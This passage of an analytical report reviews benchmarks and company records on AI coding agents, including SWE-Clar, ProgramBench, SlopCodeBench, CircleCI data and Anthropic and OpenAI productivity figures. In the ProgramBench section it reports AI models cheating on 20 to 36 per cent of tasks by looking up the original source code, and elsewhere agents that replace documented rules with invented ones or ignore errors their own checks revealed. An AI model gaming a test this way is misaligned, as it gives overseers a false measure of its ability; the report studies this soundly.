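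Trials also take so long that the tools may have changed before the results appear. Cui and colleagues' 2025 paper is about the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, and METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, mostly describes the tools of late 2025. A new trial with current agents would have the same problem. It is also getting harder to find developers willing to work without AI as more of them depend on it.

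## Tests of whether AI can specify, design and revise software

Several benchmarks from 2026 give an AI agent working alone a vague request and a client to question, which none of the controlled trials did with programmers. Some give the agent the same task with and without a full specification, which helps show whether it failed because it didn't know what the client wanted or because it knew but couldn't build it. Other tests cover more of the work Brooks called essential, such as designing a large program and revising it as the requirements change.

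### The decisions hidden in one request

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". An agent that does exactly this will charge many customers twice, because the shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost.

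With some invented details added, the request contains at least seven decisions:

| Decision | How an agent could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a time-out mean the customer hasn't paid? | From context: the logs show that most of these payments succeeded |
| May the shop charge for an order twice? | From context: the records show one charge per order, and hardly any shop would want two |
| How can the program find out whether an earlier attempt worked? | From context: the payment company's documentation explains how |
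| How long should the program wait before checking? | By trying versions: replay recorded time-outs with different delays |
| What should customers see while they wait? | By trying versions: show customers two designs and count how many leave |
| If the payment is still uncertain after a minute, should the shop send the goods? | By asking: it depends on how much risk the owner will accept |
| What should happen to past customers who paid but never got their order? | By asking: the owner could refund them or send the goods |

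The owner may not know that the customers in the last row exist. An agent that reads the logs could find them and raise the question, which only the owner can answer. It could also err by asking the owner all seven questions, when the shop's files would answer three of them.

Trying different versions takes much longer for some decisions than for others. Replaying old time-outs takes minutes, but testing two waiting screens on real customers could take weeks.

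### Asking the client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to ordinary commissioned work. Its 100 tasks are built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files, and can question a simulated client, another language model with access to the full requirements. Once the agent chooses to stop asking questions, it has to build the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

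GPT-6 Astra passed 67 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63 per cent, and the weakest of the nine models passed 39 per cent. The gap between the top two is well within the margin of error. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the agents look worse than they are. Each task has about five requirements, so an agent that had an independent 92 per cent chance of meeting each one would pass only 66 per cent of the tasks.

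For two cheaper models, Li and colleagues also varied how much information the agent could get:

| What the agent could use | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| The request, the files and answers from the client | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so those failures came from building the software. Its pass rate was 26 percentage points lower when it had to find out the requirements for itself, which suggests that it left questions unasked or didn't use the answers well. Asking questions still raised its pass rate from 6 to 49 per cent, so much of its apparent inability was due to missing information.

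The 6 per cent figure understates how much Luna could work out without the client. In a separate quiz about the requirements, Luna scored about 41 per cent using only the request and files. But the acceptance tests also require exact details, such as the command that starts the program, and no agent could guess all of them. Some of the gain from asking therefore came from learning conventions that a real client might not care about.

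When the client had fully disclosed a hidden requirement, the nine models gave wrong answers about it only 3 to 6 per cent of the time. They therefore had more trouble getting the client to disclose requirements than understanding what the client told them.

The simulated client was easier to deal with than real clients are, because it had every requirement from the start and another model checked its replies for accuracy. The agents also had instructions to ask about critical details, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. GPT-6 Astra helped write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it a slight advantage.

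### Requirements the client doesn't know

Liu and colleagues tested agents in a situation like the checkout example, where the client's understanding is incomplete. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The vague version of an instruction covers at most two of the five, and in most tasks one or none. The agent can find the rest in the code and records or by running experiments, and human reviewers checked that the evidence for them was available.

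After a failed attempt, a simulated user sees a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent gets four attempts in all. The table gives the share of tasks on which four of the models met all five requirements:

| Model | Full instruction, first attempt | Vague instruction, first attempt | Vague instruction, by fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
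| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

The agents had access to all the information they needed, so the drop on the first attempt reflects a lack of ability more than missing information. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it made up. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the error but never fixed it. Most of the others were breakdowns such as endless loops, which were especially common among small models.

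The agents worked out some of the requirements. MiMo met about 3.5 of the five on its first attempt, although the instruction covered only 0.7 on average. It met some of these without having to infer them. When told to follow the instruction literally, it still met 2.4, presumably because ordinary competent code satisfies some unstated requirements.

Another benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, gives agents a high-level goal and leaves them to find the project's conventions and constraints. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company that runs benchmarks, reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced what it calls a "tasteful" solution on 33 tasks. All three succeeded on only 13 tasks, but at least one succeeded on 55. Those 55 tasks therefore contained enough information for some model to succeed, yet each model failed on 22 of them.

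Liu and colleagues found that the opening instructions in 56 of 100 real conversations between users and coding agents left out something the work turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and a better agent could in principle have inferred 52 per cent of them from the project itself, but the rest had to come from the user.

Agents did much worse on the research tasks, which included machine learning experiments. Even with full instructions, the eight strongest models met all the requirements on 49 per cent of research tasks, compared with 89 per cent of software tasks. Vague instructions also reduced their scores by a larger proportion on research tasks. The likely reason is that violating a software requirement often produces a visible error, while an experiment with a missing control still runs to the end and prints a plausible number. The test included no Claude or GPT-6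 models, so these results don't cover the newest models.

### Designing a whole program

Missing requirements can do more damage when an agent writes a program from scratch. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a misunderstanding usually affects only one fix when the agent is changing an existing program, but in a new program it can affect the architecture, public interfaces and choice of dependencies.

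*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests design more directly by removing most of that uncertainty. Agents get a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They choose the programming language, the data structures and how to divide the code. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and the C compiler tinycc.

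The original program acts as a complete hidden specification. If an agent doesn't know what the new program should do with an odd input, it can run the original on that input. Yang and colleagues compare this to questioning a product manager, but a product manager may be unsure or change their mind. The agent still has to decide which inputs to try and design a structure that can produce all the right outputs.

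In May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully reproduced any program. To do so, an agent had to pass all of a program's tests, and the median program has 770. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the programs. Unlike the human programmers who wrote the originals, the models also tended to put everything into one file with long functions.

The zero result is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls to the model per program, at a cost of 33 cents, which is hardly a serious attempt to rebuild software that typically had 22 contributors and was nearly eight years old. Yang and colleagues used a deliberately simple harness and the models' default settings, so the test measured what the models did without much encouragement to persist.

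Newer models may also do much better. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers tried Claude Fable 5, its safeguards refused prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened at a rate of 100 per cent on ProgramBench, so a score obtained that way does not measure Fable 5's own ability.

ProgramBench also bans internet access. When Yang and colleagues lifted the ban for four models, a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger ones for cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain. An agent that copies the source avoids the design work, although a legal copy of existing software would be the best solution for many clients.

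### Changing a program again and again

Brooks considered constant change an essential property of software, and a program that passes its tests may still be hard to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents extend their own code. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

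One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, and later stages add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. Adding a language is fairly easy if the agent kept its rules for Python in a separate part of the first version, but if it spread them throughout, it has to rewrite much of the code.

The benchmark measures two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function gets a weight:

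weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the combined weight of functions with more than ten paths, divided by the total weight of all functions. Suppose a program has ten functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each, and one with 30 paths and 100 lines. The small functions weigh 20 each, or 200 together, and the large function weighs 300, so erosion is 300/500, or 0.6.

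Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77 per cent of runs and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Those projects weren't attempts at the same problems, but their code also deteriorated less often and more slowly.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* gives more recent scores. The table shows the share of stages that each model passed by three standards, and the state of its code:

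| Model | This stage and all earlier ones | This stage alone | This stage's core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

On the strictest standard, GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.5 by three stages out of 196, a surprisingly small improvement given how far the same models have advanced on other coding tests. Bloat has improved much more, with GPT-6 Astra's verbosity half that of GPT-5.5 and roughly as low as the 2.3-fold ratio implies for human projects. Its erosion varies with the effort setting, rising to 0.70 at a lower one.

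Many of the failures come from requirements that the specification implies but doesn't state. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests, which cover explicitly described behaviour, on more than two thirds of the stages. It passed the full set of tests for a stage, including hidden edge cases and error handling, on less than a third. Under the strictest standard, one missed case in the second stage can also cause every later stage to fail.

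It isn't clear that messy structure causes the failures. Agents passed fewer core tests in later stages, but those stages may have been harder. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to write cleaner code, the first versions were less verbose and less eroded, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without the instruction. The share of correct solutions fell by 2.3 percentage points. If cleaner code helped agents much within three to eight stages, that share should have risen.

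*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents may not need the same software structure as people. Programmers divide software into modules that hide their inner workings largely because human working memory is small. A language model can take in far more code at once, so hiding parts of it may force the model to guess what those parts do. Daniel Jackson and Eagon Meng of MIT draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Challenges of AI-Based Software Development* (2026). They propose making programs more modular, so that each request to a model needs only the relevant code.

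Neither proposal includes a test that settles the question. Wang and colleagues also accept that, besides helping human memory, modules limit unintended interactions and let people replace one part without touching the others. Those two benefits would remain if every programmer were an AI. Whether other agents can build on the code may be a more useful measure than tidiness. LibraryDesignBench, which Snorkel AI also lists, scores agents on designing reusable code for other agents, and its best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a pass rate of 48.9 per cent.

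### Moving Claude to a new kind of chip

Anthropic reports using AI to fit its software to an outside system, a new type of chip. Each family of AI chips needs its own versions of the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations. In a November 2026 video for investors, partly transcribed by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown said that supporting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. He said Anthropic's model Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with "basically no human intervention", adapting or writing almost all the kernels.

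If the account is accurate, the gain is far larger than any measured in a controlled trial of AI coding. But Brown was selling shares in the company, and gave no details of how well the first version ran or how much work followed. "Running" could mean anything from producing correct text to serving customers as cheaply as on other chips.

Brooks might have called this work essential because AMD designed the chip's rules and Anthropic can't change them, but nobody had to decide what the software should do. Claude already ran on three other chip families, so Mythos could presumably compare each new kernel's output with a known correct answer and find out within minutes whether a change had worked. The versions for those chips served as a specification, much as the original programs do in ProgramBench.

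By contrast, Phoenix had to exchange data with 34 human resources systems whose rules lay partly in the habits of the departments that used them, and a mistake might surface only when someone's pay was wrong. The AMD port is good evidence that agents can do large, intricate conformity work when the target is fixed and feedback is quick, but it's weaker evidence about systems like these.

The port also matters for AI research because it affects the supply of compute. If a company can start using a new type of chip within days, it can buy from whichever manufacturer has chips available, which reduces the waiting that limits experiments.

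### Does the work move into the specification?

*The Specification Paradox* argues that as models get better at producing code, the result depends more heavily on people writing correct and complete specifications. A flaw in the specification that a programmer would once have noticed while coding now goes straight into the program, the tests and the documentation. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* finds the same shift in published research and in talks, essays and posts by well-known people in the field. This is evidence of what these people believe about the change, but the study didn't measure how programmers spend their time.

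SWE-Clar supports part of this view. Luna's pass rate rose from 6 to 75 per cent when it received the complete requirements, so a good specification helped more than any plausible improvement in its coding would have. But Luna recovered 62 per cent of that difference by asking questions, so a person didn't have to write the specification in full. The agents in TiGanEval also sometimes inferred an organisation's unstated objectives, though not reliably, whereas *The Specification Paradox* holds that language models don't.

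Companies that sell coding agents say their models can already handle vague requests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a test at Cursor, which makes a code editor. One task consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model will challenge the user. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9 per cent on the whole test, a record at the time. An engineer at Cursor said he no longer had to keep repeating his goals.

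Error reports are a favourable test for an agent, because everyone agrees that the program shouldn't crash and the cause is somewhere in the code. Fixing one is like making the decisions in the checkout example that can be settled from context. A high score on such tasks doesn't show that an agent will recognise when a decision should be left to the owner.

Benchmarks can hardly test decisions that nobody has made yet, because researchers have to fix the right answer in advance to grade automatically, as a list of requirements, a set of hidden tests or a working program. The agent then has to recover an existing specification. The grading can also be unfair, because a sensible choice fails if it differs from the one the researchers chose.

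Krentsel and colleagues explain that real clients can't always supply that specification, because people often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. A company might not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent pays out a four-figure sum. Training a model to predict the client's judgments wouldn't fully solve this, because the model could match every past decision and still misjudge a new kind of case.

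The Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar give a rough idea of how many requirements emerge late. In conversations where clients added requirements after the initial request, an average of 69 per cent of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions might have drawn out many of these. The other 31 per cent came later, perhaps because the client had seen an early version, though we can't tell from the timing alone. Li and colleagues put the late requirements into the simulated client's instructions from the start, and where a client had changed a requirement, they used the final one. An agent in the benchmark could therefore ask about requirements that a real freelancer might have discovered only by showing the client something that was wrong.

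## Records from companies that build software with AI

Company records cover work that trials and benchmarks leave out, such as the changes whole teams make over months to products with real customers. But they rarely include a proper comparison group, and most of the firms that publish them sell something to programmers. In most of these records, the amount of code has risen sharply, while finished software has increased much less.

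### Changes started and changes finished

Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Because of the extra volume, the company reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests and monitors software and how it undoes bad releases.

However, a merged change isn't a fixed amount of work. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports, from the company's own data, that developers using AI assistants completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more pull requests, while delivery by their companies as a whole stayed flat. If both figures cover the same developers, each task took about 64 per cent more pull requests than before. A manager who counted only pull requests would think output had nearly doubled. Faros sells software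 for measuring engineers' work, so it gains if managers distrust simple counts.

The largest set of records comes from CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests a program whenever somebody changes it. CircleCI calls each run a workflow. Programmers usually develop a change on a separate "feature branch" and then merge it into the main branch, the shared version that goes to customers. The number of runs on feature branches therefore roughly indicates how much work is under way, and the number on the main branch roughly indicates how much gets finished.

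CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) used 28 million workflows from September 2025. The average number of runs had risen by 59 per cent in a year, but most of the growth was at the top:

| Position in the ranking | Change on feature branches | Change on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile | +49% | +1% |
| 95th percentile | +85% | +26% |

CircleCI concluded in a report that fewer than one team in 20 could handle the extra code without slowing down, and it recommended its own testing products to the rest. The software consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the report (Powell and Schmitt, 2026).

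Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, finds the bottleneck credible but not the claim about one team in 20. A workflow run is neither a release nor a feature, and the report gives the top group an average run time of six seconds, which is too short to test much. The figures in the top row of the ranking also can't all describe one fixed group of teams. At the 95th percentile, runs on all branches together rose by 97 per cent, more than the 85 and 26 per cent rises for the two kinds of branch. This can happen if the company ranked each kind of run separately, in which case the 85 and 26 per cent may describe different teams.

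The median figures are less vulnerable to these problems, and they have improved. In CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery report* (2026), feature-branch runs rose 7.7 per cent between March 2025 and March 2026, while main-branch runs were level. By August, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40 per cent since the first quarter, and the number on main by 17 per cent. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, adds that the median main-branch workflow still ran only about 1.7 times a day.

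The newsletter explains the danger of unfinished work with Little's law, a result from operations research:

average time per change = changes in progress / changes finished per week

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes ten a week takes two weeks to finish each one. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes ten a week, each change takes four weeks. The team may feel more productive even though customers wait twice as long for each change.

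But not all the extra runs on feature branches are unfinished work. An agent that submits its code five times to see whether the tests pass adds five runs for one change. The median ratio is 3.9 feature-branch runs for each run on main, compared with 1.3 at the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs. Those 20 increased their main-branch runs by 72 per cent in a year. CircleCI credits their efficient testing, but it chose them for their high totals, which tends to favour organisations that have just grown a lot. Teams that put small changes straight onto the main branch would also have a low ratio, however well they test.

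### Failures, repairs and review

CircleCI found that the share of main-branch runs that succeeded fell from around 85 per cent in 2023 and 2024 to 70.8 per cent in September 2025, the lowest in more than five years, then rose to 76.7 per cent by March 2026. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failed build, 13 per cent longer than a year earlier. The company blames AI-generated code, but its figures don't separate changes written by AI from the rest. A failed run may also have caught a mistake before any customer saw it.

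DORA, a research programme at Google, asks developers about failures that reach customers. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work. People who used it more reported delivering changes faster, whereas the previous year's survey had found the opposite. They still reported more instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned repairs. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's explanation that these estimates compare people with the same traits, environment and processes. Such adjustments can't cover every difference, and a team under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and break more things.

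Google DORA's latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), still relies on the 2025 survey. In that survey, 61 per cent of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, so the results mostly describe chatbots and code completion. Of the outcomes studied, AI use was most strongly associated with individual effectiveness, followed by instability. DORA infers that developers gain more time from working faster than they lose to instability. That doesn't follow, because the estimates are in standardised units based on survey answers, which can't be converted into hours. Google sells AI coding tools and cloud services, and the report is a guide to making the business case for such tools.

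The report's worked example uses assumed numbers to show how failures can offset gains. A company with revenue of $100 million releases six more features a year. A third of them succeed, and each success raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, which brings in about $1 million in total. The company also goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and the share that fail rises from 5 to 6 per cent. At four hours of downtime per failure and $100,000 an hour, the additional failures cost $344,000, about a third of the gain.

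The one-third success rate comes from earlier research. It matters for Brooks's argument because, if two thirds of new features bring in no extra money, a company that became twice as good at choosing features would gain as much as one that built twice as many.

Firms also keep mentioning the burden of review. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which teams complained of pressure on reviewers and worried about reliability. Chen and Stratton's finding about code review fits this report, and is useful here because it didn't come from a company selling a remedy.

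Atlassian, which also sells developer tools, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so some of the work may have moved up to managers. But it seems unlikely that better tools saved people so much less time. Developers may have been too optimistic in the earlier survey, as those in METR's trial were.

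### Anthropic's code, poll and session scores

AI companies use their own strongest models before anyone else can, so their records may show what to expect at other firms. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents and benefit if customers and investors believe the agents transform research.

Anthropic attributes more than 80 per cent of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released Claude Code in February 2025. The figure excludes scripts and experimental code. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when those are included.

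The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which makes the 80 per cent harder to interpret. If an engineer still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, that code would now be an eighth of what they merged. Claude's share would be 87.5 per cent even though it had replaced none of the engineer's own work. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review, which is plausible, but the share alone can't show it.

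The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad them. Data from the rest of the industry are another reason for caution. GitHub, where programmers store much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for 14 billion in a year, but few people would say that the world's programmers are getting 14 times as much done.

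A poll in March 2026 comes closer to measuring productivity. Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate such gains. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as METR's developers, about 1.5, the real gain was about 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether that factor applies to different people using much better tools.

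Anthropic also scores sessions in which its staff use Claude Code. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier.

One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

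Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and it may miss the same mistakes as the copy that did the work. Users also won't correct errors they don't notice. Anthropic points out that the mix of tasks changes too. Staff may also have learned which problems to hand over. Still, a rise of 50 percentage points is large, and Anthropic says staff have been correcting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year.

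### OpenAI's agents and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, use agents. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

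The research organisation as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday. That is roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described this as three days of research output for every human day. But OpenAI measured running time, so an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding something useful. OpenAI repeated the number in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain by buying more AI.

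In August 2026, people who ran experiments at OpenAI ran a record number per person. OpenAI notes that this coincided with greater use of Codex, but also that its supply of compute had grown significantly since 2025. More chips would have allowed more experiments even if the agents had contributed nothing. The count also doesn't show whether the experiments got smaller or whether anyone learned more from them.

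Researchers have also been giving agents longer tasks, and success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. In the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks in that group on their own. Some of those interventions may have been corrections, and others may have supplied a preference the agent had no way to know.

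Agents seem to have taken over a lot of technical support at OpenAI. Posts to one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for help have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. One team stopped holding office hours because it wanted to spend the time on other improvements. These are better signs of saved labour than running time, because people stopped needing some of the help they used to get from colleagues.

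### From eight times the code to faster research

An eightfold increase in code can shrink to a much smaller increase in research progress. In this example only the first number is real, and the rest are invented to show how the reasoning works:

| Step | Assumption | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| Count merged lines | Anthropic's figure | 8 times |
| Allow for longer code | Each job takes 1.6 times as many lines as before | 5 times |
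| Allow for less valuable jobs | Two jobs in five are worth half as much as the others | 4 times |
| Allow for repairs | A quarter of the output fixes earlier mistakes | 3 times |
| Allow for experiments | Half of each project was waiting for experiments, which take as long as before | 1.5 times |

The first adjustment is for length, because a longer program that does the same job is no more useful. Agents in SlopCodeBench wrote more repetitive code than human programmers. Anthropic says that many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code, after rating it worse in late 2025, though not all staff agree.

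The second adjustment is for jobs that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes should not count as four years of progress, although they were clearly worth something.

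Anthropic's figure counts only merged code, so it excludes changes still waiting for review. But reviewing takes time that could be spent on research, and reviewers who hurry let through mistakes whose repairs later add to the line count. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude read every proposed change too. In a test on past incidents, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

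The last adjustment is to apply Amdahl's law to compute. Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running several projects at once, until they run out of chips. An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure facilities, and within a week the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Other models' use of processors rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI says this matches reports of researchers finding other uses for the chips, so they probably had plenty of experiments waiting.

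The final number could be much higher under other assumptions. A team that builds infrastructure and rarely waits for experiments would keep the threefold gain. Lines of code can also understate progress, since a ten-line change that makes training more efficient may be worth more than a month of ordinary programming. Such a change also frees chips for more experiments.

### What is left for people

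OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When it sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and run monitoring have also grown notably.

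This suggests that people still do the planning, but it's weak evidence, because plans are short. A decision to drop one experiment and run another takes a sentence, while the code for the new experiment may take thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of these decisions, planning would still be a tiny share of their output.

Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, which is another sign that choosing what to work on has become harder to keep up with than doing the work. Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work, and imagines people spending most of their time on it while Claude does the rest. But neither company has published a breakdown of its researchers' hours, and the bottleneck at Anthropic suggests that they may spend many of those hours reviewing code.

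If people spent their whole working day setting direction, that wouldn't show whether Brooks was right. In the twelve-week project, planning fills the whole schedule once coding and testing take no time, even though nobody plans more than before. Brooks would have expected this from a very good tool. But people would also spend most of their time planning if AI did all of the coding and half of the planning.

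The size of the overall gain is more informative. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain on the same projects requires AI to speed up or take over at least three quarters of the original work. Even the 2.7-fold figure would require about 63 per cent, whereas Brooks guessed that at most half of the work was accidental. So unless Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains more than twofold, either AI is doing some essential work or accidental work made up more of their jobs than Brooks guessed.

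Most of the companies' own examples suggest that a large share of the difficulty is accidental. The training crash was an open-ended problem, but it was caused by a debugging option, and nobody had to decide what the training jobs were for. At OpenAI, monitoring runs and troubleshooting are among the uses of agents that have grown notably. These chores may take up more of a researcher's week than of an ordinary programmer's, because research code changes constantly and runs on thousands of chips that can fail. On this reading, Brooks's distinction still holds, but his estimate of the accidental share is too low for AI research.

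## Tests of AI on research tasks

Most of the essential work in writing a payroll program is deciding what the program should do. In AI research, most of the essential work is choosing the question, defining success and interpreting the results.

Tests of AI on research differ mostly in how many of these decisions people make in advance:

| Test | What people decide | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
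| Anthropic's training-code task | The goal, the starting code and the measure | How to change the code |
| PostTrainBench | The goal, the starting model and the measure | Training data and method |
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong project | The problem and the measure | Hypotheses and experiments |
| Anthropic's next-step test | The problem and the work so far | What to try next |
| METR's evaluation-design task | The general purpose | What to measure, and how |

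### Making training code run faster

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

Jack Clark lists the average results in *Automating AI Research*. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025. Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times faster in November, Opus 4.6 made it 30 times faster in February 2026, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April. A skilled researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

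A 52-fold gain is possible only if about 98 per cent of the original running time was avoidable. Code for a real training run is unlikely to contain that much waste, and Anthropic warns against reading the number as a real-world speed-up. It puts more weight on how the models compare with each other and with the human researcher. But the human result reflects at most one working day, and someone with a month might achieve well over a 4-fold gain.

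Even so, the models improved greatly at this kind of work within a year. But people had chosen the goal and the measure, and the correctness checks served as a specification. The results also needed little interpretation, because a faster time is better.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a similar task in a pilot experiment to measure how much a better model helps a person. Participants got eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to give up AI, which avoided the main problem in METR's follow-up trial with programmers. But because the experiment compared one model with another, it can't show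 how much either one helps compared with no AI.

Models have also made rapid progress on reproducing published research. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a paper and asks it to install everything, run the code and answer questions about the output. According to Clark, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent by December 2025, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past machine learning contests, the top score rose from 16.9 per cent in October 2024 to 64.4 per cent in February 2026. In both benchmarks, somebody else has chosen the problem and knows what a good answer looks like.

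### Training a model to score higher

PostTrainBench gives the AI more choice. An agent gets a small base model and a benchmark, and must train the model to get the highest score it can on that benchmark. The test uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science, programming and health. In April 2026 the models trained by the best agents averaged between 25 and 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the official versions of the same models, which the companies' own researchers had trained.

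That comparison is unfair to both sides. The official versions have to be good at many things, while the agent only had to raise one score at a time, but the companies presumably spent far more time and compute on each model. The best agents at the time ran on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have since had several successors, so the gap may well have narrowed.

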